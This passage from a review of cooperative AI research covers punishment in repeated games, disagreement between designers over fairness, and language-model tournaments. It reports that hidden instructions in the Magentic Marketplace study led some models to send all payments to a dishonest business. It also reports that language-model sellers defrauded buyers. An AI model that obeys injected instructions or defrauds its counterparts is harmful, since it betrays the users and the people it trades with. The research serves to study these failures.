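They want penalties just severe enough to deter deviations. Designers also need to agree on how long punishment lasts. Suppose one designer's agents punish for two rounds and another's expect only one. After a single slip, the second round of punishment looks to the other agent like a new defection, and the two may keep punishing each other.

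The agents must also report their rewards honestly. Clifton and Riché leave open how to stop a principal from misreporting its rewards to get a more favourable plan. They suggest using mechanism design, the study of rules that give participants an incentive to be honest.

### When designers disagree about fairness

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, consider principals, such as two companies, that train agents separately and then deploy them together. Their simplest example is a repeated game in which the players need to choose the same action.

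| | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A designer who wants the highest total payoff chooses B for both players, and one who wants to help the worse-off player chooses S. A third, who wants to maximise the product of the players' average payoffs, tosses a coin between the two, which gives averages of 3 and 1.5. All three standards are impartial, but if one agent insists on B and the other on S, both get nothing.

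Stastny and colleagues tested this with agents trained with LOLA, the shaping method described earlier, and with versions of amTFT that maximise different measures of welfare. Separately trained agents typically cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In two games with unequal positions, they did somewhat worse even when they shared a measure of welfare, and much worse when they didn't. In an unequal version of the Coin Game, amTFT punished some of its partner's moves as defections, although the partner was following a different impartial standard.

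The proposed remedy is to give the agent a set of acceptable standards. If its partner seems to be following another standard in the set, the agent picks again at random instead of punishing the partner. Coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common.

Stastny and colleagues warn that a partner can exploit this flexibility. In the game above, suppose each designer either insists on a preferred standard or accepts both, and two flexible agents are equally likely to end up with either. Ignoring the rounds they need to reach agreement, the designers' payoffs are:

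| | Designer 2 insists on S | Designer 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| Designer 1 insists on B | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Designer 1 accepts both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each designer does best by insisting on their own idea of fairness if the other is flexible, and by being flexible if the other insists, so they are playing Chicken over whose idea their agents will follow. The method also requires each agent to know its partner's rewards.

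### Learning among people and other algorithms

Some algorithms do well with strangers without any such agreement. In *Cooperating with Machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) compared 25 algorithms across the range of two-player games with two actions each. Only S++ was among the best on all six performance measures at every game length.

S++ works as follows:

1. It uses the description of the game to compute a set of strategies, including several equilibrium strategies and a simple learner.
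2. It keeps an aspiration level, the average payoff it believes it can achieve.
3. It chooses a strategy that could meet this level and follows it for several rounds.
4. It adjusts the level according to what it earned, then chooses again.

A version called S# also exchanges messages. It announces the actions its current strategy calls for and favours strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal.

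Crandall and colleagues ran three studies in which 220 people played 472 games. In the last study, 66 people played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a turn-taking game, either with each other or with the algorithm, without knowing which. Some could send messages from a fixed list before each round. Without messages, pairs of people didn't cooperate often, and neither did people paired with the algorithm. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation for both kinds of pair. The algorithm made more threats, while people gave more praise, and many participants couldn't tell whether their partner was human.

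Two copies of S# cooperated much more than two people did. Many people broke off successful cooperation, which almost always lowered their own payoff, and a sizable share didn't keep their promises. S# usually did what it announced, because its messages came from the strategy it was about to follow.

These results show that an agent can learn to cooperate with unfamiliar partners within a few rounds. But S++ knows the payoffs from the start, so it only has to learn about its partner. An agent in an unknown game would have no description of the game to compute its strategies from, and its first proposals would be guesses.

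### Why selfish learners can lose out

Designers may copy whichever learning rules earn the most. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated this process in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*. Their main example adds 2 to every payoff in the running example. Each player has a strategy that responds to the previous round, and regularly considers a slightly altered version. A selfish learner adopts the altered version if doing so raises its own payoff. A learner using the alternative, fairness-mediated team learning, usually adopts changes that raise the total payoff when the players' payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when they are far apart.

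Only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. If just one player used the alternative rule, nearly all pairs cooperated, even when both started by always defecting. When both defect, their payoffs are equal, so the team learner tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. This lowers its own payoff, and the resulting gap between the players shifts its aim toward fairness, which keeps it from drifting into unconditional cooperation. It learns to cooperate mainly in response to cooperation. Once that response is strong enough, the selfish partner earns more by cooperating too.

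Both goals are necessary. A learner that optimized only for the total was as easy to exploit as the reward-sharing teams described earlier, and one that optimized only for fairness ended up with equal but low payoffs.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the more successful rule spread. Selfish learning won when matches had fewer than about 20 learning steps. Once matches reached about 60 steps, team learning won even if only 0.1% of the population used it at the start. A firm that judges its agents by their first few weeks might therefore select the selfish rule. Selfish learning could also survive in games where selfish pairs already reach the highest total, such as some versions of the snowdrift game (also called Chicken).

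The team learner needs access to both players' payoffs, and the simulations let it evaluate each change exactly. Its partner was a simple selfish learner rather than an agent trained to exploit it.

McAvoy and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played a computer program. Against a generous program, people's rate of cooperation rose from about 31% to 85%. Against an extortionate one it stayed at about 33%, although cooperating was just as profitable. People may therefore refuse to cooperate with an agent that has learned to extort simple learners. In a related experiment where people were told they were playing a computer, the difference in cooperation disappeared.

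### Language models among strangers

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested how language models from different makers play the prisoner's dilemma without any prior agreement. In their tournaments, small models from OpenAI and Google played each other and ten classic strategies, and successful players gained copies from one phase to the next.

In one tournament, each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2.2%. The OpenAI model had died out by the third phase, as Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. Tit-for-tat and the grim trigger also died out. With these payoffs, a defector gains 2 immediately and loses only about 0.67 on average even if retaliation is permanent, because most matches end before the other player can respond, so better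 retaliation couldn't have protected cooperation.

When matches had only a 10% chance of ending each round, these two models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku cooperated in 92% to 96% of their moves. Besides the models, that tournament included only one classic strategy and a random player, so the models mostly played against capable partners.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested newer models in every possible pairing across four social dilemmas. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash. Each was told to maximise its own points. The researchers compared single games with four arrangements that might support cooperation:

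- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and see each other's recent moves.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but see each new partner's recent history.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator with a published plan choose their moves.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after better-scoring models had repeatedly replaced worse ones.

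| Arrangement | Average | GPT-4o | Best model | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | −13% | 14% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 50% | 65% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 32% | 34% | 40% | Not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories | 23% | 26% | 32% | Not tested |
| Mediation | 70% | 24% | 87% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 45% | 114% | 100% |

In single games, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the dilemmas, while the newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o earned less than it would have if everyone had defected. Mediation and contracts raised its score, but it still scored far below the newer models. With contracts, the best model earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, so contracts can also help a capable agent take a larger share.

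*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft Research in which customers' agents look for restaurants or contractors and negotiate with the businesses' agents. The researchers gave some businesses fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to the customer's agent. These tricks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden instructions often diverted all payments to the dishonest business. Every model also accepted the first offer it received in 60% to 100% of cases, so a business could gain more by answering quickly than by offering a better deal. The experiment compared how models resist manipulation, and doesn't show how agents from different makers treat each other.

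None of these models updated its weights during the tests. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave their models only the history of the current match, Tewolde and colleagues showed theirs the last three rounds, and Bansal and colleagues used a market in which agents didn't have to adapt to past transactions. Most of the theory assumes that a punished agent learns to stop defecting. A deployed model can adjust within a match, but if it starts the next one afresh, it will defect on that partner too. Punishment can still influence the designer, who may retrain or replace a model that keeps losing. The selection step in *CoopEval* imitates this slower process, and it raised cooperation sharply wherever one of the tested arrangements was in place.

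### Better algorithms or better institutions

One view is that safety should come from the learning algorithm, because an agent can't rely on others for protection. An algorithm that guarantees a minimum payoff still does so if a contract fails or a mediator is corrupt. Repeated play also needs no outside authority, and it supported almost full cooperation in *CoopEval* once weaker models had dropped out.

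Others would change the game through institutions such as identity, contracts and reputation. Suppose an enforceable contract in the running example makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 1.5. Defecting on a cooperator then earns −1.5 instead of 0, and cooperating with a defector earns −1.5 instead of −3. Cooperating is therefore better by 0.5 whatever the partner does. Even a selfish Q-learner without memory would learn to cooperate, and nobody would have to work out whether a partner was defecting or exploring.

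Retaliation depends on partners having lasting identities. If a partner can defect and return under a new name every round, a tit-for-tat agent will cooperate with it each time. The partner earns 0 a round and the agent earns −3. A fee of more than 1 for each new identity would make this unprofitable. The agent could instead start by defecting on newcomers, but two tit-for-tat agents that both did so would never begin to cooperate.

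Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four institutions can support cooperation among rational players if repeated play is likely enough to continue, but universal defection remains an equilibrium, so none of them guarantees cooperation. Reputation did poorly in their tests partly because the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports a similar problem in markets where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Over repeated rounds, language-model sellers often defrauded language-model buyers. The buyers seemed to focus mainly on prices and didn't punish the fraud enough to stop it. Market rules designed for people may also work poorly for these agents. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), Struski, Swistak and colleagues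 replaced the human traders in classic auction experiments with language models. Prices moved towards equilibrium more slowly or not at all, and the trades were less efficient.

On present evidence, a designer who can get contracts enforced should rely on them more than on retaliation, especially for short encounters. *CoopEval* supports this only for known games, because its models could read the payoffs before proposing terms. In an unknown game, the agents would first have to learn which moves harm whom. Until then they can't specify what the contract should penalise, and each agent still needs an algorithm that limits its own losses.
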